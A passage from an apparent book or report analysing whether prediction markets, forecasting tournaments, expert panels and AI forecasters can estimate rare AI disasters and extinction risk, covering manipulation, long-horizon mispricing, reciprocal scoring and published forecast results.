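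Bettors have also pressured the people who supply the facts. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent at the *Times of Israel*, wrote in March 2026 that people with money on Polymarket had threatened to kill him unless he changed a report about an Iranian missile. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, admitted that somebody made an unauthorised edit in November 2025 to its map of the war in Ukraine, shortly before a Polymarket contract was settled using that map. The admission doesn't prove that whoever made the edit was trying to win a bet.

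Bettors could also tamper with the instruments used to settle a market. In April 2026, France's weather service filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, after sudden jumps in the readings coincided with winning bets on Polymarket. The complaint doesn't prove tampering, but warming a temperature sensor wouldn't take much skill.

The CFTC's November rule requires US exchanges to report each contract's outcome, and the exact data source used to settle it, by noon on the next business day. This should help investigators notice when a lot of money depends on a small or easily influenced source, but it doesn't make the source more reliable.

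### When the company reports on itself

All of these problems affect a contract that pays $1 if an AI developer tells a regulator by 30 June that one of its models has caused a serious incident. The price would measure the chance of a report, which may be much lower than the chance of an incident. If there is a 10% chance of an incident and a 30% chance that the company would report it, the fair price is 3 cents.

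The staff who investigate the incident and draft the report will know the answer first. Banning employees from trading would stop some of them, and the CFTC's new files would help catch those who trade on a US exchange anyway. It would be harder to stop their friends or the outside lawyers who check the draft.

An employee who holds YES could also make an incident more likely, perhaps by approving a risky update or ignoring a warning. She doesn't have to plan an attack, and it would be hard to prove that she acted for money. An employee who holds NO has a reason to prevent an incident, but if one happens, she also has a reason to describe a serious failure as a routine outage or keep the report in review until 1 July.

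Even without betting, the company has a motive to hide an incident, because reporting it can bring lawsuits, new rules and lost customers. For a large developer, these probably matter far more than anything it could win on a thinly traded market. The contract would mainly add a new temptation for individuals, though a high contract price might also make the company more nervous about reporting.

Better terms would remove some of these opportunities. The contract could settle based on when the incident happened instead of when it was reported, and stay open for another year so that a late filing still counts. It could also accept a regulator's finding, a court judgment or an independent investigation, so that no single company controls the answer.

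The exchange could also replace the all-or-nothing payment with one that rises gradually with the reported damage. If a contract pays $1 only when the damage is at least $1 billion, raising an estimate from $990 million to $1.01 billion changes the payment from nothing to $1. If the payment instead rose steadily from nothing at $900 million to $1 at $1.1 billion, the same change would add only 10 cents. An employee would have much less to gain by adjusting the estimate, but she could still profit by holding NO if nobody outside the company ever heard about an incident.

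## Can a market price an event that is rare, distant or fatal to the traders?

Traders won't correct a false price if a savings account pays them more, as the chapter on manipulation showed. The same problem can leave a disaster contract mispriced without any manipulation. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening within ten years, everybody knows this, and a safe savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar due in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰, or about 67.6 cents, today. A NO contract has a 99% chance of paying that dollar, so it is worth about 67 cents. A YES contract is worth about 0.7 cents.

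Even when YES is clearly much too expensive at 20 cents, betting against it means paying 80 cents for a NO contract worth 67 cents today. Buying NO is profitable only when YES costs more than 33 cents, and buying YES only when it costs less than 0.7 cents, so nobody gains by correcting a price within that range. In general, the range runs from pd to 1 − (1 − p)d, where p is the true probability and d is today's value of a dollar paid at settlement.

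If enthusiasts or a manipulator push the price up to 33 cents, traders seeking a profit have no reason to push it back down, though it won't necessarily drift that high on its own.

### Paying traders to wait

An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on the money it holds. The figures below apply if the price stays constant and traders move each interest payment to the 4% account.

| Interest the exchange pays | YES prices that nobody gains by correcting |
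|---|---|
| None | 0.7 to 33 cents |
| 3.5% a year | 0.9 to 7 cents |
| 4% a year | 1 cent only |

In early December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% on cash and open positions to customers with an average balance of at least $250. The rate had been 4.05% at launch in October 2024, according to Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. Kalshi can change the rate at any time, so traders can't count on it for ten years. Kalshi also pays interest on a contract's latest price, so a trader who buys NO at 93 cents and sees it fall to 70 cents earns interest on only 70 cents.

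According to its *Positions & Tokens*, Polymarket was paying 4% in May 2026, but only in eligible markets. A list it published earlier that year named 13 of them, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, so a ten-year contract on AI would have earned nothing.

Even Kalshi's rate is too low for someone who would otherwise own shares. If she expects the shares to return 10% a year and ignores their risk, she won't bet against the disaster until YES costs about 51 cents.

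*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) finds that contracts whose outcome is almost certain trade below $1 when settlement is far away, because traders have to wait for their money. Paying interest on deposits narrows this discount. So does a Polymarket feature that releases part of the deposit when a trader holds NO on several outcomes of which only one can happen. That feature would help someone who bets against an AI disaster in each of ten separate years, because she can lose at most one of the bets. But she would still have to leave about a dollar on deposit to bet that no disaster will happen at all.

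### How accurate are distant prices?

The main evidence comes from *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013), which compared prices with outcomes in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were fairly accurate close to settlement but more biased when settlement was over 100 days away.

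Intrade already paid interest at a bank's rate on balances above $20,000, but the bias persisted. Page and Clemen suggest that skilled traders have better uses for their money. Someone who expects to make 2% on each trade can earn over 10% by reinvesting the money five times, but not if a single contract ties it up all year.

Page and Clemen's theory also predicts that if banks pay 5% interest, nobody motivated by profit would trade a contract priced below 5 cents with more than a year to run. People did trade such contracts, and the lowest prices were more accurate than the theory implies. Page and Clemen suspect that the remaining traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. Traders with those motives may not price an AI disaster accurately. The longest market in the data ran for less than two years, so the results can't show how a ten-year contract would behave.

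Berg, Nelson and Rietz (*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, 2008) found that the Iowa Electronic Markets beat polls even when the election was more than 100 days away. This is good evidence that prices contain information about distant events. But polls measure how people would vote today, so a market can beat them and still be biased.

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested the remedy of paying interest on open positions, using simulated traders. Ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 each received $10,000 and a clue about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They could buy contracts or invest elsewhere. When settlement was two years away instead of four days, the average pricing error rose from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, far less than the 6 points theory predicted. Paying interest removed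 83% of the increase and raised the share of wealth the traders kept in the market from 17% to 62%.

The effect on participation is probably the more important result, because prices in busy markets seem to recover faster from manipulation. But Maresca had dropped the most cautious traders after a pilot in which they rarely bought contracts, and language models may not invest as people do. For a rare event, even an extra error of 0.7 percentage points is large, since it could raise a 1% probability to 1.7%.

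### Telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000

Markets on rare events are also prone to the favourite–longshot bias, the overpricing of cheap contracts described in the first chapter. People may overestimate small chances or enjoy a cheap bet with a large prize. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern in Kalshi's prices with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The cost of tying up money could also contribute by discouraging people from buying NO.

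Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found evidence against some of the simpler explanations for the bias. Buyers of long shots on Polymarket lost money at every level of experience, and even in markets without fees. If deposits were the main cause, losses should have been smaller where traders could use one deposit to back several NO contracts, but they weren't. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found that the bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts but didn't clearly shrink as trading increased across the other four-fifths.

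An observer can't simply subtract the usual bias from the price of an AI contract, because technology accounts for only 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket and the results for that category depend on how one weights the purchases.

Suppose YES trades at 1 cent when the true chance is 0.1%. A trader who buys NO pays 99 cents for an expected profit of 0.9 cents. She would earn as much in under three months from a savings account paying 4% a year. If the market settles later than that and the exchange pays no interest, she will not make the trade, even though the price of YES is ten times too high.

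Checking such a price against events takes a long time because it requires hundreds of unrelated questions. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 630 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, about six should happen. If the true chance is 0.1%, probably one or none will. An observer who concludes "1%" after three or more disasters, and "0.1%" after fewer, will be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. No cut-off is that reliable with many fewer than 630 questions. Nobody has 630 AI disasters to score, and they wouldn't be unrelated anyway, because one breakthrough in hacking could affect dozens of them.

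### Who wants to bet on a blackout?

Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) that most useful questions attract too few traders. They divide traders in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who profit from better analysis.

Savers want their money to grow, but one trader's gain in a forecasting market is another's loss, and the exchange takes a fee. Gamblers want quick results. In March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win that summer's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a minor tennis match then in progress. Sharps want to trade against savers and gamblers, and have good reason to stay away if they find only other sharps. They also want a large market, because a 1% advantage in a $1 billion market is worth $10 million, while a 10% advantage in a $50 million market is worth only $5 million.

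Whitaker and Mazlish didn't expect forecasting markets to grow much beyond their size in 2024, and they were badly wrong. They were more accurate about which subjects would attract money. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up 90% of spending on Polymarket up to March 2026.

My Awesome Newsletter's *Response to "Why prediction markets aren't popular"* (2024) objects that weather contracts have the same drawbacks as prediction markets, yet people trade them. But energy companies lose money in mild winters and will pay to protect themselves. A contract on AI accidents might find similar customers, such as hospitals that depend on an AI system. A contract on whether AI will pass a test of dangerous abilities has fewer obvious customers.

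### What a subsidy buys

Without such customers, somebody has to pay traders to take part. The sponsor of the blackout contract in the first chapter risks about $39,000. An analyst who discovers that the risk is 10%, not 2%, can expect to make $843 by trading on it. If she discovers that the risk is 1%, she has to tie up $6,931 to correct the price and can expect to make $31, which a savings account would earn on the same amount in six weeks.

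To offer the first analyst an expected profit of $100,000, the sponsor would have to risk about $4.6 million. If 2% was the right starting price, the sponsor's expected loss would be at most about $116,000, but it would still need to have the full $4.6 million available.

Whitaker and Mazlish think few sponsors will pay for these markets. Everyone can read the price for free, so each potential sponsor would rather let another one fund the market. A single good team of forecasters is cheaper than a crowd and can explain its reasoning. They also doubt that extra accuracy is worth much, because most people would do the same thing at 60% as at 63%. That argument is less convincing for disasters, where the difference between 2% and 10% could decide whether the grid planner pays for protection. A government could reasonably fund a few such markets, since it doesn't need to charge the people who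 use the forecast.

The sponsor must also be careful about what it rewards. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* says the exchange pays traders who leave offers open near the current price. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the CFTC told exchanges to check whether people were earning rewards through wash trades.

### When the winners are dead

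A subsidy can't make the price of a contract on human extinction reflect the risk. A YES share pays out when money is useless, so it is worthless to traders whether they think extinction is 1% or 50% likely.

They should also agree on the value of NO. If people survive, NO pays $1 in ten years, and 67.6 cents in the savings account grows to the same amount. If nobody survives, both are worthless. Each of them would therefore pay up to 67.6 cents for NO, and YES could trade anywhere between zero and 32 cents regardless of their beliefs. If the exchange paid 4% interest, NO would be worth $1 and YES nothing, however great the danger.

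A speculator might still buy YES hoping to sell it to someone more frightened. The price would then measure what traders expect others to pay, which is some evidence about fear but not a probability of extinction. It might rise after an alarming headline.

### Lending to a pessimist

One way around the problem is to pay the pessimist upfront. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

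The loan makes sense for Yudkowsky only if he spends the money. If he saves it, he gets no benefit from it if the world ends, and he will probably have less than he owes if the world survives. The loan is attractive only to someone who values spending $100 now more than the chance of having to repay $200 later.

This makes it hard to work out a probability from the terms, because people differ in how much they prefer to spend money now.

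| Yearly discount on later spending | Chance of doom above which borrowing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |

A bet between two well-known people can also have other motives. Yudkowsky said he was partly trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

Loans like this are hard to turn into a market. The lender has to trust the borrower to have $200 in 2030, and an exchange can't remove that risk by holding the money, because the borrower needs to spend it. Strangers would therefore charge extra for the risk of default, and an observer couldn't separate that charge from their views about AI.

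### Reading the bond market

Governments already borrow enormous sums for 30 years at a time, so perhaps their interest rates contain a forecast. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. If they expect AI to make them rich, they also have less reason to save. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

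r = ρ + h + γg

where ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of spending, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Long-term rates were low at the time, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

The argument has an advantage over an extinction contract, because a pessimist can borrow at today's low rate and spend the money now instead of having to collect after the end of the world. But a 1% chance of extinction over ten years adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly rate, too little to notice among the other things that move it. A larger rise would be ambiguous, because if γ is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate as much as an extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk.

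Critics also doubt that investors would act on such a risk. Someone who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors come to share her fears while there is still time to spend the winnings. The people most worried about AI have far too little money to move the bond market. And workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Chow and colleagues can fairly reply that anyone who believes rates are too low has a chance to profit, but that chance is less attractive if other investors may never come to agree.

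In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) looked at US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, which suggests that the bond market reacts to AI but doesn't show why. Investors may have decided that extinction or enormous growth was less likely than they had thought, or they may have expected slower ordinary growth.

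### Betting on a smaller disaster

Traders can't collect their winnings if the event they bet on kills them. A market can avoid this problem by taking bets on an event that traders could expect to survive, such as an AI accident that kills 1,000 people. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that forecasters would then have to work out how well that event predicts the larger catastrophe.

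Suppose a contract on the smaller disaster trades at 10 cents, implying a 10% chance. If extinction has a 5% chance after such a disaster and a 0.5% chance without one, the total chance is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5%, or about 1%. The market price gives only the 10%. Somebody has to guess the 5% and the 0.5%, and a trader who bet that either was too low could not collect if extinction happened.

One could instead extrapolate from the probabilities of smaller death tolls. If each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, a 10% chance of at least 1,000 deaths implies a 0.08% chance of 8 billion. If each tenfold increase cuts the probability by only a third, the chance is 0.6%, about seven times as high. Thinly traded markets on smaller disasters couldn't measure the rate of decline precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

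A smaller disaster could even make extinction less likely, by frightening governments into acting. The price of a contract on the smaller disaster would then rise even though the long-run risk of extinction had fallen. Markets on smaller disasters are still worth having, because a disaster that killed 1,000 people would be terrible whether or not it predicted anything worse.

### If we pass the law, will there be a blackout?

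Policymakers usually want to know what would reduce a risk. A conditional market is meant to estimate a policy's effect by cancelling all bets unless that policy goes ahead. Hanson has proposed a system of government in which voters choose the goals and traders in such markets forecast which policies would achieve them.

Suppose lawmakers are considering a law that would require utilities to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks. One contract pays $1 if the law passes and a blackout follows, and refunds everyone if the law fails. Another pays $1 if the law fails and a blackout follows, and refunds everyone if it passes. The law would halve the risk of a blackout in all circumstances, but lawmakers are much more likely to pass it if intelligence agencies warn them of a serious threat.

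| | Serious threat | Mild threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of a blackout without the law | 8% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a blackout with the law | 4% | 0.25% |

If the law passes, the threat is probably serious, so the fair price of the first contract is about 3.3 cents. If the law fails, the threat is probably mild, so the fair price of the second is about 0.9 cents. A reader who compared the two would think that the law nearly quadruples the risk. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but even with more traders and more money, the gap between them would mostly reflect lawmakers' tendency to pass the law when the threat is serious, rather than the law's effect on the risk.

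Deciding by lottery whether the law took effect would solve this problem, because the threat would be equally likely to be serious with or without the law. The prices would then be 1 cent with the law and 2 cents without it. A government could use the lottery for, for example, one decision in 20 and cancel the bets on the other 19. But traders would have to tie up their money every time for a one-in-20 chance that their bet counted, which would make studying a rare event even less worthwhile.

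A legislature is unlikely to decide by lot whether to pass a law on AI. A utility that can afford to protect only half of its substations this year could more easily choose them by lot. But after a few years, it could estimate the effect by counting the break-ins at each group of substations, without needing a market.

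## Do play money, tournaments and expert panels do as well?

People who forecast an AI disaster without betting money don't have to tie up funds for ten years or survive to collect their winnings. But their forecasts can replace a market's only if they are about as accurate, and researchers have compared the two mostly on sport and world politics.

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 2004), the best-known test of play money, compared prices on two websites for 208 professional American football games in late 2003. It used the prices at noon on the day of each game. On TradeSports, people traded about $7,530 in cash per contract. On NewsFutures, about 100 people per game traded a currency they couldn't withdraw, although the richest players could use it to bid on a few prizes each month.

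The two sets of prices were equally accurate, with Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.219 for real money and 0.218 for play money. The researchers also entered both sites in a contest against 1,947 people who stated probabilities for the same games. At the end of the season, NewsFutures ranked 6th and TradeSports 8th.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Cash gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to anyone who inherited a fortune. On a play-money site, traders get rich only by forecasting well.

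Football may make play money look more accurate than it would be on AI catastrophes, though. Fans study the teams anyway, newspapers report injuries, and other betting markets already reward people for finding more information. There is no such supply of free research on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths, and Manifold's market on that question had six traders. Most of the games were also fairly even, so the test can't show whether play-money traders can tell a 2% risk from a 0.2% one.

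### Asking people for a number

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid for a larger comparison. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or to "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities and compete for the best Brier score. Participants forecast 261 world events over two seasons. Some poll members worked alone and others in teams of up to 15, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*.

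The market beat the plain average of the polls. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result. Pavel Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. The researchers left the most talented forecasters out of the comparison, so those forecasters can't explain the polls' advantage (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

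In the tournament's third year, the same team, the Good Judgment Project, required 535 traders to state their own probabilities before they could place an order. The team then compared market prices with these probabilities on 113 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.125 |
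| The same, weighted by track record | 0.109 |
| The same, then pushed towards 0% or 100% | 0.105 |

Each forecaster started with a weight between 0.1 and 1, which the team raised to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. Even so, the final advantage over the market was small enough to be luck. Averaging the price with the traders' stated beliefs did reliably beat the price alone, so the traders knew things their trades had not revealed.

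Prices were more accurate than stated beliefs just before a question settled, but less accurate when settlement was months away or the gap between buying and selling prices was wide. Most markets on AI disasters would have both problems, so this result favours using polls instead. However, traders in these experiments competed for rank rather than cash, and Atanasov concedes that thousands of people betting real money might do better.

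The last step in the table could be dangerous for rare events. An average of many people's forecasts usually lies too close to 50%, partly because each person knows only some of what the group knows. The team therefore replaced the average, p, with

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This formula turns 70% into 84%, which is reasonable for an election. It also turns 10% into 1.2% and 2% into 0.04%. The grid planner in an earlier chapter pays for protection if the risk of a blackout is above 6%. If her forecasters correctly told her 10%, the formula would lower it to 1.2% and she wouldn't buy the protection. Someone could adjust the formula for rare events, but would need hundreds of settled questions about them to do it well.

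More recent evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems and human forecasters. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, answered questions taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site now run by the research organisation RAND. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that, on the 57 questions that have since settled, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the sites' own forecasts (lower is better). The superforecasters had seen an earlier price for each question, so the comparison doesn't show that they could do as well without the crowd. Only Polymarket uses real money, so the result is weak evidence about large cash markets. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for AI questions alone.

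### Paying people to predict each other

A tournament can't score a forecast of human extinction any more than a market can settle it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecast instead. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people who have good records on questions with known answers.
2. They split these people into two teams that can't communicate.
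3. Each person researches the question, discusses it with her own team and states a probability.
4. The organisers work out each team's median forecast.
5. They pay each person more the closer she is to the other team's median.

Suppose the question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The three members of team A say 1%, 2% and 6%, and team B's median is 3%. If the organisers pay each member $100 minus $10 times the squared distance from team B's median in percentage points, the three receive $60, $90 and $10.

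Nobody on team A knows team B's answer in advance. Karger and colleagues argue that her best strategy is therefore to work out the truth and expect other careful people to do the same. In their model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. Her best report is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her guess of the others' forecast) / (α + π)

If she expects the others to reach her own estimate, she reports it honestly. If she thinks the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she reports 4%. The method can therefore distort the report of someone who is right but expects the others to disagree.

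Forecasters could also agree on an answer without doing the research. In the paper's example, three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They can all win by saying zero. But if everybody knows that one of the three always does the research, the other two can win only by doing it too.

Private information is another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an obscure article may ignore it in her forecast because she doubts the other team has seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the whole team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But whoever finds it must also persuade her teammates, since one person's forecast has little effect on the team's median. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on an answer, so the organisers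 would have to keep the membership secret.

### Two teams, one mistake

In a test with 1,284 people, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring. In early June 2021, participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second, under reciprocal scoring, competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. The median error was 0.53 standard deviations below the lottery group's average in the first group and 0.52 below it in the second. The lottery group's own median was 0.34 below its average, because a few very bad forecasts had pulled the average up.

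Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates. Still, people apparently tried about as hard to match a panel as to match reality. But every question resolved in less than four weeks, and the panel was good at such questions, whereas nobody knows which people would make a good panel on extinction.

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues gave two teams of a dozen top forecasters the harder job of predicting how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

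They also underestimated the size of the epidemic. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who had correctly said 379,000 for 2020 would presumably have earned less than one who said 280,000. The teams' agreement showed that they reasoned alike from the same evidence, but nobody could detect their shared error until the deaths had occurred.

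Most of the forecasters seem to have answered honestly. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

One clear advantage of reciprocal scoring over the conditional markets in the last chapter is that the organisers can ask what would happen if a law took effect tomorrow and nothing else changed. The answers then don't depend on why lawmakers might pass it. In the blackout example, good forecasters would answer 1% with the law and 2% without it. The organisers don't have to wait for a vote or hold a lottery, but they never find out whether the answers were right.

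Later research supports only some of the teams' judgements about COVID-19 policies. The teams expected a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to have little effect, and a later study of 114 European areas found the same. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

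The largest attempt to forecast human extinction took place in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they forecast the risks from dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, first alone and then in teams. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the organisers tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

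In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had four months to persuade each other and were paid to try, but neither materially changed the other's mind.

The institute tried again in spring 2023 with a smaller group of AI sceptics and people worried about AI. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was evidently about how soon such harm might happen.

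By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
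| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is weak evidence that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both also made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting much cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than happened. The people with the best short-term scores were no more or less worried about extinction than those with the worst.

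Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly better than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change scores well on a rare disaster until the disaster happens, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster would give a useful warning.

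The next batch of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters put it at 1%.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some critics think nobody should publish such estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the probability of an AI apocalypse "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases to count. In nearly every group in the 2022 tournament, individual answers ranged from 0% to about 75%. Shendruk argues that taking the median just turns many baseless numbers into one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise say forecasters have no special evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

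This criticism is largely right about extinction. The institute's own data give no reason to prefer the 3% to the 0.38%, and combining forecasts removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. A market's price on extinction would be even less informative.

But the criticism is weaker for smaller harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists more than 1,600 cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The list is incomplete, but forecasters can use it to study how often accidents happen and how serious they get.

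Officials can't avoid estimates either. If the grid planner turns down the extra protection, she is acting as if the risk were below 6%, whether or not she writes down a number. Writing it down lets others challenge her reasons, but the number becomes harmful when someone quotes it as though it were a measurement.

### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth round, held in May and June.

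The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts here, unlike in the 2022 forecasts of extinction. Experts and superforecasters both most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

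Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2035. That implies an overall chance by 2035 of roughly 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Manifold's traders gave a 73% chance of at least 1,000 deaths by then. Their question could count deaths accumulated over many years, which explains some of the difference, but the tiny number of traders probably explains a good deal too.

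The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These experts think faster progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely. The errors of 2022 therefore matter for forecasts of catastrophe, because people who expected slow progress may have given low estimates of the risk partly for that reason.

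For misuse, the panel forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI publishes a new total every year, so the organisers can score these forecasts, which they can't do for an extinction estimate.

An early report on the panel misinterpreted one of the survey's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, but it published the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid, would answer 23% despite seeing no chance of rapid progress. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected the report and its announcement,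 *Introducing LEAP*. The same mistake is easy to make with reciprocal scoring, which also pays people to forecast other people's judgements.

### AI forecasters

An expert panel takes weeks to answer a question, but an AI system can update its answer every day. Early in 2026, the best AI systems still trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest. In July, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had likely caught up.

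The leading system, from Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* (2026). It notes that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, with little chance to update. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to estimate how the humans would have done on them. The institute acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimates that the best AI systems probably scored around 31 in July on a measure used by Metaculus, against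 36 for Metaculus's top professionals.

Good Judgment's other complaint matters more for choosing between markets and their rivals. On half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters can see the current forecast from Polymarket or another site, and AI systems may rely heavily on it. Dominus examined ForecastBench's own simple models, which lack search tools, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the outside forecast and 68.1 with it. Copying that forecast would have scored 70.9.

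Of 527 AI and human entries, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market price they saw. None was reliably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The results suggest that many AI forecasters would be less accurate on questions that have no market, such as most questions about AI disasters. However, a forecast close to the price isn't necessarily copied from it, since a good forecaster and a good market should often agree.

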